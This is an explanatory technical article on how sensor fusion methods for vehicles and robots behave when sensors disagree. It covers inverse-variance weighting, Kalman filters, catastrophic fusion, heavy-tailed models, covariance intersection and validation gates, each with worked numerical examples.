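# Multisensor fusion when sensors disagree: how traditional and learned methods fail

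## What sensor fusion is and what it means for sensors to disagree

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into a single estimate of what is out there, where it is and how it moves. Robots, aircraft and self-driving cars carry several sensors because no single one works in every condition. The sensors may be identical, or they may differ in modality, the kind of signal they detect. *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001), a set of course notes, divides the problem into an unknown state of the world, a model of what each sensor outputs in each possible state, and a decision rule that estimates the state from the outputs.

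Traditional fusion uses a rule that people wrote down, with stated assumptions about each sensor's errors. Anyone can tell from the rule what it will do when two sensors contradict each other, but it goes wrong when its assumptions are false. Learned fusion uses a neural network that learns from training data how to weight the sensors. The network's response to a contradiction is implicit in its parameters, and if the sensors mostly agreed in the training data, training may never have determined that response.

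### What the sensors measure

A camera records light from the scene. According to the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), its images work well for recognising objects, road signs and lane markings, but poorly at night and in glare. A camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer depth by comparing images from two viewpoints or two moments, as Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

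Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, as US crash investigators describe in their *Vehicle Automation Report* on a fatal 2018 collision. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, which heavy rain or fog degrades. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures velocity. It keeps working in rain, fog and snow, but its resolution is low, so a person standing beside a parked van may not show up as a separate object.

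A thermal imager detects emitted energy rather than reflected light, as Mike Walters, head of product at the camera maker FLIR, explains in SPIE's *Autonomous vehicle industry remains cool to thermal imaging*. It therefore needs no headlights or streetlamps, and warm bodies appear bright against a cooler background. It loses contrast when the background is about as warm as the person, as asphalt can be after a hot day.

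Microphones can detect things that are out of sight. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, says the ones on its cars can often pick up a siren, and the direction in which it is moving, before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Wind noise at high speed interferes with the microphones, which influenced where Waymo placed them. A few vehicles carry all five modalities. Zoox's robotaxis, for example, have cameras, lidar, radar, long-wave infrared sensors and microphones, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the processors.

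The simplest reason to combine such instruments is that they measure different things. A camera can show that an object is a cyclist, and a lidar can show that the cyclist is eleven metres away. Overlap is also useful, because one sensor can still work when another fails. Miller gives the example of Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. When dust from a vehicle ahead hid the course from camera and lidar, radar could still detect metallic obstacles.

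When two sensors measure the same quantity, combining them also reduces random error. If their errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the best combination has variance 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is smaller than either. For example, two such range sensors that are each off by about a metre give a combined estimate that is off by about 0.7 metres.

### Where the streams meet

Early fusion joins raw or barely processed data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, gives the standard example, in which software projects the lidar's points onto the camera image using a calibration matrix that encodes the lidar's position and orientation relative to the camera. Middle fusion first extracts features (internal numerical descriptions of edges, shapes and larger patterns) from each stream separately, then joins them. Late fusion processes each stream separately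 until it produces something close to a finished decision, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres", then combines the decisions.

The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) reports that early fusion provides the richest information but needs precise calibration and a lot of processing, while late fusion copes well with missing data but can produce inconsistent decisions. When sensors disagree, that inconsistency is partly an advantage, because the contradictory decisions can be compared. If a network mixes the sensor streams at an early stage, it mixes in the contradiction too, and later stages need not represent it.

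Papers use the terms early, middle and late fusion loosely. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies a depth estimator as late fusion, though the estimator concatenates camera and radar features after separate encoders, which many people would call middle fusion. The formula for early fusion in *SoK* applies a feature extractor to each stream before joining them. Checking exactly what a system joins is safer than relying on the label.

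### Conditional independence

Many traditional rules rest on one assumption about errors. Two sensors are conditionally independent if, once the true state is given, one sensor's error tells nothing about the other's. Writing x for the state and z₁ and z₂ for the two readings, the joint likelihood then factorises:

$$P(z_1, z_2 \mid x) = P(z_1 \mid x)\,P(z_2 \mid x)$$

The assumption is that the readings are related only because they both depend on x. If they were unrelated, as Durrant-Whyte remarks, there would be little point in fusing them. Engineers like this assumption because they can then test each sensor by itself, write down a table of how often it gives each output in each state, and multiply the tables when readings arrive.

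A worked example from the same notes shows how this multiplication can resolve a disagreement. A target is of type 1, of type 2, or absent, and the three states are equally likely at the start. Sensor A is good at detecting targets but cannot tell the types apart. Sensor B discriminates well between types but often misses targets. Suppose A outputs "type 1" and B outputs "type 2". The likelihoods of A's output under type 1, type 2 and no target are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and those of B's are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Multiplying them pairwise and rescaling the products to sum to one gives probabilities of 0.154, 0.692 and 0.154. Type 2 is the most probable state because A's label is equally likely under either type and so carries no information about type. If instead A detects nothing and B outputs "type 1", the most probable state is "no target", with probability 0.87.

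So a rule of this kind needs no special clause for disagreement, provided that the tables are right and the errors are independent. The second condition is easy to break without noticing. In the notes, a second, separate "type 1" output from sensor A lowers the probability of "no target" from 0.10 to 0.024. If a software bug delivers the first output twice, the probability should stay at 0.10 because there is no new information, but the formula still gives 0.024.

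Weather, like the bug, can make sensor errors dependent. Fog degrades camera and lidar together, so if x describes only the pedestrian, an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. Including the fog in x may restore independence, but the designers must then anticipate fog and find a way to estimate it. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong together.

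### Five situations that look alike

Take a pedestrian in dark clothes who is crossing an unlit road 40 metres ahead of a car with a camera, a thermal imager and a radar. It is a realistic hard case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall and has a negligible effect on dark roads, as IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports. (The numbers in the rest of the example are invented.)

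In the mildest kind of disagreement, the radar gives a distance of 40.2 metres and the camera software gives 38. The radar is typically off by 0.3 metres and the camera's estimate by 3, so a gap of 2.2 metres is ordinary noise. The right response is to average the two distances, with most of the weight on the radar.

Ambiguity is different because it can arise even when every reading is correct. The thermal image shows a warm patch at the edge of the road. 4brad's *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras* lists pedestrians, animals, tailpipes and warm tyres among the things that thermal imagers pick out well, and at 40 metres a small patch could be any of several of these. More thermal images, however sharp, may not settle which it is, but a sensor with different ambiguities can. The radar return shows something moving sideways at walking pace, which rules out the tailpipe of a parked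 car.

The collision that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 began with an ambiguity of this sort. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that an Uber test car struck her as she crossed the road at night, outside a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that radar detected her about six seconds before impact and lidar soon after. For the next five seconds the software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane rather than across the car's path. Both sensors had detected a real object, but the software could not classify it correctly because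 it did not recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

Two readings conflict when they cannot both be right, assuming that they concern the same thing and that their stated error models hold. Suppose a thermal imager outputs "person" while the camera software outputs "empty road", and a pedestrian was as likely to be there as not before either reading. The thermal imager outputs "person" 90% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when no one is, and the camera software correctly outputs "empty road" for 98% of empty roads. Whether the outputs conflict then depends on how often the camera misses pedestrians. If it misses 2%, as measured in daylight tests, this pair of outputs has a probability of only 1.8% with a pedestrian there and 9.8% without. The outputs conflict, and multiplying the probabilities for each sensor gives a 16% chance that a pedestrian is there. If the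 camera misses 60%, as measured at night, the pair has a probability of 54% when someone is there, so the outputs no longer conflict and the chance of a pedestrian is 85%. Using the daylight error rates at night would therefore create a false conflict, because they treat a dark image as much stronger evidence of an empty road than it is.

An undetected fault or corruption is a condition of one sensor, so it can exist without any conflict between sensors. If a knock turns the thermal imager's bracket by three degrees, images still arrive on time and look normal, and the stated error is unchanged, but the pedestrian now appears two metres to the left, perhaps on the pavement. By day, this may produce a conflict with the camera. At night it may produce none, because the camera contributes little and the radar measures angle too coarsely to detect a two-metre shift. The daylight table shows that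 conflict can also occur when all the hardware is working as designed.

The last case is a missing sensor, where the thermal stream stops and the system registers that it has stopped. This is the easiest of the five cases for the multiplication rule, because the sensor's factor drops out of the product and the estimate becomes less certain, as it should. But if the software fills the gap with the last good frame or a block of zeros and passes that on as data, the missing sensor becomes an undetected corruption, such as a frozen image of an empty road.

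The size of a disagreement alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A two-metre gap is normal noise for the camera's distance estimate but would be alarming from the radar. The thermal imager's two-metre shift causes most of its harm when no other reading conflicts with it.

### Disagreement as information

Sensors disagree for many reasons, and smoothing the disagreement away discards evidence about the cause. Suppose a thermal imager places pedestrians three degrees to the left of where the camera places them in every one of a hundred well-lit encounters. Random noise would average out, so the offset must have another cause, and its consistency suggests a misaligned mounting bracket. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one's bracket is misaligned, but adding a third may.

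Sometimes only the disagreement between sensors shows what is happening. If the microphones pick up a siren while the cameras show an empty street, both are correct, and there is probably an ambulance around the corner. If the camera software detects a human figure where the thermal imager detects a flat surface at the temperature of its surroundings, an advertisement on the back of a bus would explain both outputs, but it could not be identified from either one alone.

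Sensors may also disagree because they have detected different objects. Suppose the radar gives a distance of 40 metres and the camera's estimate is 25, a gap too large for their errors to explain. There may be a second pedestrian, nearer to the car, whose weak radar return the software discarded. Both readings would then be correct, but for different people. A rule that assumes a single pedestrian and averages the two distances equally gives 32.5 metres, where nobody is standing. Either sensor alone would have located a real person, so the combined estimate is worse than either reading. This is known as catastrophic fusion.

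## Averaging sensors by their stated uncertainty

The standard way to combine two measurements of one quantity is a weighted average in which the more precise sensor counts for more. Suppose two sensors read z₁ and z₂, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂². Assume that each is right on average and that their errors are independent. Any average of the form wz₁ + (1 − w)z₂ is then also right on average, and its variance is

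$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$$

The derivative with respect to w is zero when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², and there the variance is smallest. Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of its variance, and the best estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2 + z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

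This method is called inverse-variance weighting. For the earlier readings of 40.2 metres from the radar and 38 metres from the camera, the radar gets 99% of the weight, and the estimate is 40.18 metres with a standard deviation just under the radar's 0.3 metres.

Multiplying the likelihoods of the two readings leads to the same formula if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the algebra shows what happens to the disagreement. The product of the two curves is

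$$e^{-\frac{(x-z_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}}\; e^{-\frac{(x-z_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}} = e^{-\frac{(x-\hat{x})^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}}\; e^{-\frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}}$$

The last factor depends on the gap between the readings but not on the unknown distance x. It is the same for every candidate distance, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which removes the measure of how badly the sensors disagree.

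### The same rule over time

A Kalman filter repeats this average as a target moves. At each step it starts from a prediction x⁻ with variance P, carried forward from earlier readings. When a new reading z arrives with variance R, the filter computes

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x^+ = x^- + K(z - x^-), \qquad P^+ = (1-K)P$$

The gain K is the fraction of the distance from the prediction to the reading that the estimate moves. Substituting the formula for K into the other two gives x⁺ = (Rx⁻ + Pz)/(P + R) and P⁺ = PR/(P + R). These are the inverse-variance formulas with the prediction in place of one sensor. Before the next reading, the filter uses a motion model to move the estimate forward in time and adds variance, called process noise, to allow for accelerations the model cannot predict.

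A real tracker estimates position and velocity together, so covariance matrices replace the variances. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) expresses both the fusion of two estimates and the Kalman update using inverse covariance matrices. In this form, both operations add precisions, just as they do in one dimension.

Neither K nor P⁺ depends on z. For a linear filter with a fixed schedule of readings, an engineer could therefore calculate the stated uncertainty for a car's whole journey before it starts.

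### Forty metres and sixty metres

Suppose a camera measures the distance to a pedestrian as 40 metres and a radar measures it as 60 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The weights are equal, so the combined estimate is 50 metres. Its standard deviation is 2/√2, or 1.4 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's. The 95% interval runs from 47.2 to 52.8 metres and contains neither reading. The estimate and standard deviation would be the same if both sensors had read 50 metres.

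Under the stated error models, the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 metres. A gap of 20 metres is about seven times that, and would occur by chance about 1.5 times in a trillion. At least one assumption must therefore be wrong. Perhaps one sensor has a fault, the sensors have detected different people, or the stated uncertainty of 2 metres was far too optimistic. But the variance formula has no term for z₁ − z₂, so the fused variance is the same as if the readings had agreed.

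Repeated readings make the problem worse. If the pedestrian stands still and each sensor repeats its reading ten times, a filter without process noise still puts her at 50 metres, but its stated standard deviation falls to 0.45 metres. Process noise would set a lower limit on the standard deviation, but that limit doesn't depend on the readings either.

The average of 50 metres is exactly right if the camera reads ten metres short and the radar ten metres long. But if one sensor works and the other is broken, the average is off by ten metres, and the working sensor by itself would have been more accurate. Engineers can't tell these cases apart from the two readings alone, so they usually run the readings through a validation gate first, which discards any that are too far from the prediction.

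### Why a bad channel can gain influence

In *Robust Sensor Fusion*, Movellan and Mineiro (1998) study catastrophic fusion using the example of a car telephone that recognises spoken digits from a microphone and a camera pointed at the speaker's mouth. Sometimes the radio drowns out the voice, and sometimes something hides the lips. They say the fused system should, at a minimum, do no worse than sound or video alone over a wide variety of conditions.

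Their recogniser combines the two channels by multiplying likelihoods, as in the target-type example from Durrant-Whyte's notes. In an earlier conference paper, *Bayesian Robustification for Audio Visual Fusion*, Movellan and Mineiro state that this rule guarantees the lowest possible expected error rate, provided that each channel's model is correct and the channels are conditionally independent. A model trained on clear images of lips is incorrect once something covers the lips, so the guarantee no longer holds.

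One might expect the covered camera to contribute nothing. In fact its influence tends to grow, and the proof is short. Each channel turns its signal into a list of N numbers, x. For each word there is a prototype μ, the list that the channel would produce without noise, and the model assumes normal noise of a fixed strength σ. If two words are equally likely beforehand, the video's contribution to the choice between them is

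$$D = \frac{\lVert x-\mu_1\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where a positive value favours word 2. Multiplying out the squares cancels the terms in x², and what remains is linear in x:

$$D = \frac{2\,x\cdot(\mu_2-\mu_1) + \lVert\mu_1\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Adding a contamination kU to the video, where U is a random direction and k is the strength, changes D by 2kU·(μ₂ − μ₁)/σ². This change grows in proportion to k unless U is exactly perpendicular to the line between the prototypes, which has probability zero. Whether it favours word 1 or word 2 depends on the direction of U, not on the word spoken. The audio's contribution stays the same size, so a strong enough contamination overrides it.

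The effect appears even in one dimension. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The log evidence for the prototype at 1 (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is half of D) is then x − 0.5. A reading of 2 gives 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. A reading of 10 gives 9.5, or odds of more than 13,000 to 1, even though it is nine standard deviations from the nearer prototype and any engineer would suspect the channel. The odds are still high because the rule uses only the ratio of the likelihoods and ignores that both are tiny.

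Movellan and Mineiro's remedy is to stop treating the noise level as known. For each word, their method finds the σ that best explains the signal, which is the distance from the prototype divided by √N, and then compares the words using those values. The idea goes back to the statistician George Box, who proposed in 1980 to replace a fixed assumption about a parameter with a probability distribution over it. With σ estimated in this way, the video's contribution becomes

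$$D = N \log \frac{\lVert x-\mu_1\rVert^2}{\lVert x-\mu_2\rVert^2}$$

A signal that fits no word now counts as a sign of noise. Far from both prototypes, the two distances are nearly equal, so their ratio approaches 1 and D approaches zero. In the one-dimensional example, the log evidence falls from 0.69 at a reading of 2 to 0.11 at a reading of 10.

The remedy can overstate the evidence when a reading falls close to a prototype. At a reading of 1.01, the log evidence is 4.6, compared with 0.51 when the noise is fixed at 1, because a single number that happens to land near a prototype makes the noise look tiny. The method needs many numbers per decision to estimate the noise reliably.

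Movellan and Mineiro's simulation fits that reading. They generated two-channel signals for two words and contaminated the simulated video with increasing strength, running 10,000 trials at each level. They deliberately used contamination that was not normally distributed, to violate the assumptions of both rules. Under strong contamination, the old rule, which treats the noise as fixed, did worse than sound alone. The new rule, which estimates the noise, never did worse than the best possible audio-only system when each channel had 100 numbers. With two numbers per channel, it was still clearly more robust than the old rule, but Movellan and Mineiro don't claim that it always matched the audio-only system.

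### The speech experiment

They then tried both rules on recordings of twelve students, each saying the digits "one" to "four" twice, for 96 utterances in all. They trained the recogniser on clean recordings of eleven speakers and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for every speaker. They degraded the sound by mixing in noise from a car on a busy highway with a talk-radio station playing, and the video by covering part of the image with a grey patch. Including clean and missing versions of each channel, there were 64 combinations of sound and video, and they tested both rules on each. The percentages below are for clean sound, from which the audio module alone identified 95.8% of the digits.

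| Image area hidden | Fused, noise level fixed | Fused, noise level estimated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 96.9% |
| 40% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 93.8% |
| 80% | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| 100% | 61.5% | 93.8% |

A completely grey image carries no information about the word, and the video module alone scored 25% on it, which is chance for four words. When that image was added to perfect sound, the fixed-noise system misrecognised 33 of the 92 utterances that the audio module had got right. A fixed discount chosen in advance evidently didn't prevent these errors, since the recogniser already multiplied the video's contribution by 0.18, the factor that had given the best results in earlier work on the same recordings.

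With the noise level estimated, the score on a fully hidden image was 93.8%, which does not differ significantly from the audio module's score. When both channels were clean, estimating the noise led to one more error in 96 utterances. It also added only a modest amount of computation, with one or two rounds of re-estimating the variances for each test signal.

Movellan and Mineiro conclude that the new rule doesn't exhibit catastrophic fusion, but their own results contain exceptions. With 20% of the image hidden, the video module with estimated noise scored 62.5% by itself. Adding sound too noisy to be useful (a signal-to-noise ratio of −100 decibels) lowered the score to 41.7%, no better than the old rule's 43%. With 10% hidden, the same noise lowered the score from 74% to 64.6%. The heavier weight on sound may be part of the reason, but they don't discuss these cases. The evidence that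 the method shuts out bad video is strong, at least for four words and twelve speakers, but the evidence that it shuts out bad audio is mixed.

The paper does list other limits. The noise estimate restarts with each utterance instead of building on earlier ones. People speak differently in a noisy place, which changes both channels at once. The method also uses only the single most probable noise level, whereas a full treatment would average over all of them.

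The formula also leaves full influence to a signal that is clear but wrong, because it reduces influence only when a signal fits no word well. If a well-lit video clearly shows a mouth forming "two" while the microphone picks up "four", the video's distance to the wrong prototype is small, so its estimated noise is low and it keeps its full influence. The camera's reading of 40 metres is a similar case, because 40 metres is an ordinary distance for a pedestrian and only the radar gives reason to doubt it.

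### Error models that allow for large mistakes

The compromise at 50 metres results largely from assuming that errors are normally distributed, which penalises each error by its square. If the pedestrian is at 50 metres, both sensors are wrong by five standard deviations, and the squares sum to 50. If she is at 40, only the radar is wrong, but by ten standard deviations, and the square is 100. The assumption therefore makes two large errors far more probable than one huge error. With real equipment, where one sensor may simply fail, the single huge error is often more probable.

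A heavy-tailed distribution gives large errors more probability than a normal distribution does. Far from the centre, the density of Student's t distribution, a common choice, falls as a power of the error, while a normal density falls exponentially in the error's square. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on how such distributions behave when sources of information conflict. Models built on normal distributions typically produce a compromise, which O'Hagan and Pericchi consider unrealistic when it contradicts every source. Heavy-tailed models typically favour one source and reject the other, wholly or in part, as the conflict becomes more extreme.

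Suppose there is a third sensor, and the readings are 40, 60 and 61 metres. If we model the sensors' errors as normal with equal variance, the estimate is the plain average, 53.7 metres, which is not close to any of the readings. If we instead model each sensor's error with a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2 metres, the most probable distance is 60.2 metres, and the reading of 40 metres gets only about 1.5% of the weight.

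With only the original two readings there is no majority, and the t model gives a curve with two peaks, at 40.6 and 59.4 metres. The density at 50 metres is about a seventh of that at either peak. The peaks are equally high because the sensors are equally trusted, so the model favours neither reading. The conflict does show in the standard deviation, which is 8.9 metres, compared with 1.5 if both readings were exactly 50. Under the normal model, the standard deviation is 1.4 metres in both cases.

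The gap needed to split the curve depends on the tails. In this model, two readings less than 6.9 metres apart produce a single peak at their midpoint, so the model still averages readings that disagree modestly.

Later processing can easily lose the two peaks. A Kalman filter keeps only a mean and a variance, and the mean of the two-peaked distribution is still 50 metres. A program that passes on only the mean again places the pedestrian where neither sensor detected her.

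Designers can break the tie by giving the sensors different tails, but this decides in advance which sensor the model will favour when they disagree. If the camera's errors follow the t distribution and the radar's stay normal, the distribution of the distance has a single peak, at 59.2 metres. This is sensible if cameras sometimes make wild errors and radars never do. But if the radar is wrong, the model rejects the camera's correct reading, and the stated uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistake. Designers therefore need evidence of which sensor can fail badly, just as they need evidence of each sensor's ordinary accuracy.

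The proofs that O'Hagan and Pericchi review cover models ranging from a single observation of a single unknown to many unknown locations and scales. They admit that these results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use, and they describe the gaps theorists would have to fill before modellers could rely on built-in robustness. Gagnon (2021) has since studied heavy-tailed priors in regression, where the prior information conflicts with the data. These settings still differ greatly from a car's perception system, in which objects come and go and each sensor fails in its own way.

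### Counting the same evidence twice

The readings of 60 and 61 metres prevailed because they agreed, much as in a majority vote. Their agreement is good evidence only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors are radars that picked up the same reflection from a guard rail, the heavy-tailed model rejects the one sensor that was right.

Correlation also makes the stated uncertainty too small when the readings agree. For two sensors with equal variance σ² and correlation ρ between their errors, the average has variance

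$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

For the 2-metre sensors, this gives 1.4 metres if ρ is 0, 1.9 metres if ρ is 0.8 and 2 metres if ρ is 1. Correlation also limits the benefit of adding sensors. The average of ten such sensors would have a standard deviation of 0.63 metres if their errors were independent, but 1.5 metres if each pair had a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more sensors would never bring it below 1.4 metres.

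If engineers know the correlation they can include it in the weights, and the optimal formula for that has long existed. Often they don't know it. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby describe three ways in which correlations arise:

- Two filters follow the same target, and the target does something that neither motion model foresees. If a van brakes hard, both predictions overshoot in the same direction, even if the filters run in different cars and have never exchanged data.
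- Two estimates contain the same information, because both used one sensor's reading or because one system sent its estimate to the other.
- The sensors themselves interfere with each other, so that their noise is related.

Systems that exchange estimates quickly become overconfident when they count shared information more than once. Suppose cars A and B each measure the distance to a stationary van once, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. B sends its estimate to A, which combines it with its own and correctly calculates a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. A sends the result back. B combines it with its own reading as if the two were independent, although half of what A sent came from B, and calculates a standard deviation of 1.2 metres. After ten such messages, the stated standard deviation is 0.17 metres, but the true one is still about 1.45 metres because there are only two measurements.

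The next real measurement then has almost no effect. With a stated standard deviation of 0.17 metres, the Kalman gain for a fresh reading from a 2-metre sensor is 0.007, so a reading ten metres from the estimate moves it by seven centimetres. In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. Fusion that ignores the correlation works fairly well at first, but by the time the van turns, the filter's stated uncertainty has become too small and the track overshoots the turn. This is a single run, though they describe the behaviour as typical.

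### Covariance intersection

The usual protection is covariance intersection, which Noack, Sijs and colleagues (2017) credit to Julier and Uhlmann's work of 1997. In one dimension, for estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it computes

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad \hat{x} = P\left(\frac{\omega x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

with ω between 0 and 1, chosen to make P as small as possible. The only change from inverse-variance weighting is the pair of factors ω and 1 − ω. Since they sum to one, any information contained in both estimates counts once in total. In the example of the two cars, the stated standard deviation would stay at 2 metres however many messages they exchanged.

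With this method, the stated variance is never smaller than the true one, whatever the correlation, provided the same is true of each input. In one dimension, the worst case is perfect correlation, when the standard deviations a and b that the two errors contribute to the result add up to a + b. For any ω strictly between 0 and 1, (a + b)² is at most a²/ω + b²/(1 − ω), which equals P with the weights above.

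The drawback of covariance intersection is that it has to allow for perfect correlation even when there is none. For two estimates of the same distance with variances of 1 and 4, inverse-variance weighting would reduce the variance to 0.8. Covariance intersection gets the smallest P by setting ω to 1, which returns the better estimate unchanged and ignores the other. Forsling and colleagues remark of the same example that no fusion takes place.

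Covariance intersection does better when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar is accurate to 0.3 metres in distance and 3 metres sideways, and a camera is accurate to 3 metres in distance and 0.3 metres sideways. Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 0.42 metres in both directions. If the errors were independent, ordinary fusion would give 0.30 metres, so keeping the guarantee doubles the stated variance. With several dimensions, it also takes some extra computation, because software generally has to search for the best ω numerically.

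This caution is unavoidable when nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that covariance intersection then gives the best possible bound, though not necessarily for three or more estimates. Partial knowledge of the correlation allows tighter bounds. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes fusion with no such knowledge as mature and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

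None of this deals with readings that contradict each other. For the camera at 40 metres and the radar at 60, any ω gives a stated standard deviation of 2 metres, and equal weights again put the pedestrian at 50. The stated error is more cautious than 1.4 metres, but the estimate is still five standard deviations from both readings. The guarantee assumed that neither sensor's error was understated, and with readings 20 metres apart at least one almost certainly is, unless the sensors have detected different objects. A related method, covariance union, accounts for the gap by widening the stated error until it covers every candidate. For readings of 40 and 60 metres, it gives 50 metres with a standard deviation of about 10. Julier, Uhlmann and Nicholson, in *A Method for Dealing with Assignment Ambiguity*, apply it to a navigation system that detects a landmark but can't be certain which one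 it is.

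## Deciding whether two signals come from the same thing

Every averaging rule assumes that the readings come from the same source. Inverse-variance weighting determines how much each sensor counts only once someone has decided that both measured the same pedestrian. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, point out the same assumption in models of human perception that weight each sense by its reliability. Those models can't account for what happens when a sight and a sound are far apart. In traffic, the assumption of a common source is often the first to fail. A radar may stay accurate to 2 metres all day, but its strongest return can come from the pedestrian one moment and the van behind her the next.

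### The validation gate

A validation gate needs a measure of when a reading is too far from the tracker's prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula. For a reading z, a predicted reading z̄ and a covariance matrix S for the difference between them, the tracker computes

$$m^2 = (z-\bar z)^\top S^{-1}(z-\bar z)$$

In one dimension, m² is the squared gap between the two readings divided by the sum of their variances. If the error models hold, m² follows a chi-square distribution, so an engineer can look up the threshold that m² will fall below for a chosen share of correct readings. For a single measured quantity and a share of 95%, the threshold is 3.84.

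Suppose a tracker has followed the pedestrian by camera and predicts a distance of 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The radar then reads 60 metres, with the same standard deviation. The squared gap is 400 and the combined variance is 8, so m² is 50. The tracker accepts only readings within 5.5 metres of its prediction, so it discards the radar's reading and stays at 40 metres instead of moving to 50.

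A 95% gate also discards one correct reading in twenty, or one every two seconds from a sensor that delivers ten a second, so engineers often choose wider gates. *FusionCore* (2026) describes a fusion filter for robots that gates every measurement, usually with a threshold that 99% or 99.9% of correct readings would pass. In one demonstration, the satellite position reading jumps by 500 metres. Its m² is 60,505, far above the threshold of 16.27, and the filter's estimate doesn't move. But a wider gate also accepts more errors of moderate size. At 99.9%, the gate around 40 metres extends 9.3 metres either way, and a reading of 49 metres gets the same weight as a reading of 41.

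### When the prediction is wrong

The value of m² is the same whether the reading or the prediction is wrong. If the pedestrian is really at 60 metres and the track started from an incorrect camera estimate of her distance, m² is still 50 and the tracker discards the correct radar reading. If the radar had started the track, the same gate would have discarded the camera reading, so the result depends on which reading arrived first.

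This gets worse over time, because each further camera reading near 40 metres passes the gate and lowers the filter's estimate of its own error. After ten such readings of a stationary pedestrian, a filter without process noise calculates a standard deviation of 0.63 metres, the gate has narrowed from 5.5 metres to 4.1, and a radar reading of 60 metres now gives an m² of 91. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) notes that filters can diverge, meaning that their error stops shrinking, particularly when they underestimate that error.

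Many trackers can recover when no reading passes the gate. The tracker in *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026), which follows one drone from another, continues on prediction alone. Its uncertainty grows, which widens the gate, and after a set number of missed steps it restarts the track from the next valid cluster of lidar points. For the pedestrian, the prediction's standard deviation would have to reach about 10 metres before a reading of 60 metres passed the 95% gate, and the estimate would then jump to 59.2 metres. But if the camera keeps repeating its mistake, some reading always passes the gate and this recovery never begins.

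Counting rejections for each sensor would help reveal that something is wrong, though not whether the problem is in the radar or the track. If the error models held, a 95% gate would reject five measurements in a row by chance about once in three million runs of five.

Readings that pass a gate also make the sensor look more consistent than it is, because the gate has removed the large deviations. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) calculates the effect for two measured quantities and a 95% gate. The average m² is 1.685 for accepted readings, compared with 2 for all readings. If an engineer took the lower average as proof of a better sensor and reduced the stated variances to match, the gate would narrow and reject more correct readings.

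### Which reading belongs to which object

On a busy street, the tracker also has to match readings to objects, a task called data association. It first applies gating, which in dense traffic can cut the candidates for one track from dozens to a handful, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. An assignment algorithm then looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance.

Suppose a tracker predicts one pedestrian at 40 metres and another at 43, and the readings are 42 and 45. Both readings are closest to the second pedestrian, so matching each to its nearest prediction would leave the first with none. The tracker can avoid this by choosing the complete pairing with the smallest sum of squared distances. Matching in order gives 4 + 4 = 8, while matching crosswise gives 25 + 1 = 26, so the tracker matches them in order and places both pedestrians 2 metres farther away than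 predicted.

This works well when the objects are far apart compared with the sensor's error. Suppose a tracker knows exactly how far away two people are, and a sensor measures those distances with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If one person is 10 metres farther away than the other, the best pairing is wrong about once in 5,000 attempts. If the difference is 1 metre, it is wrong 36% of the time, and no algorithm can do better with distance readings this noisy. A wrong pairing gives each track the other person's reading. If the two are walking in opposite directions, the tracker may then predict that the person stepping into the road is about to leave it.

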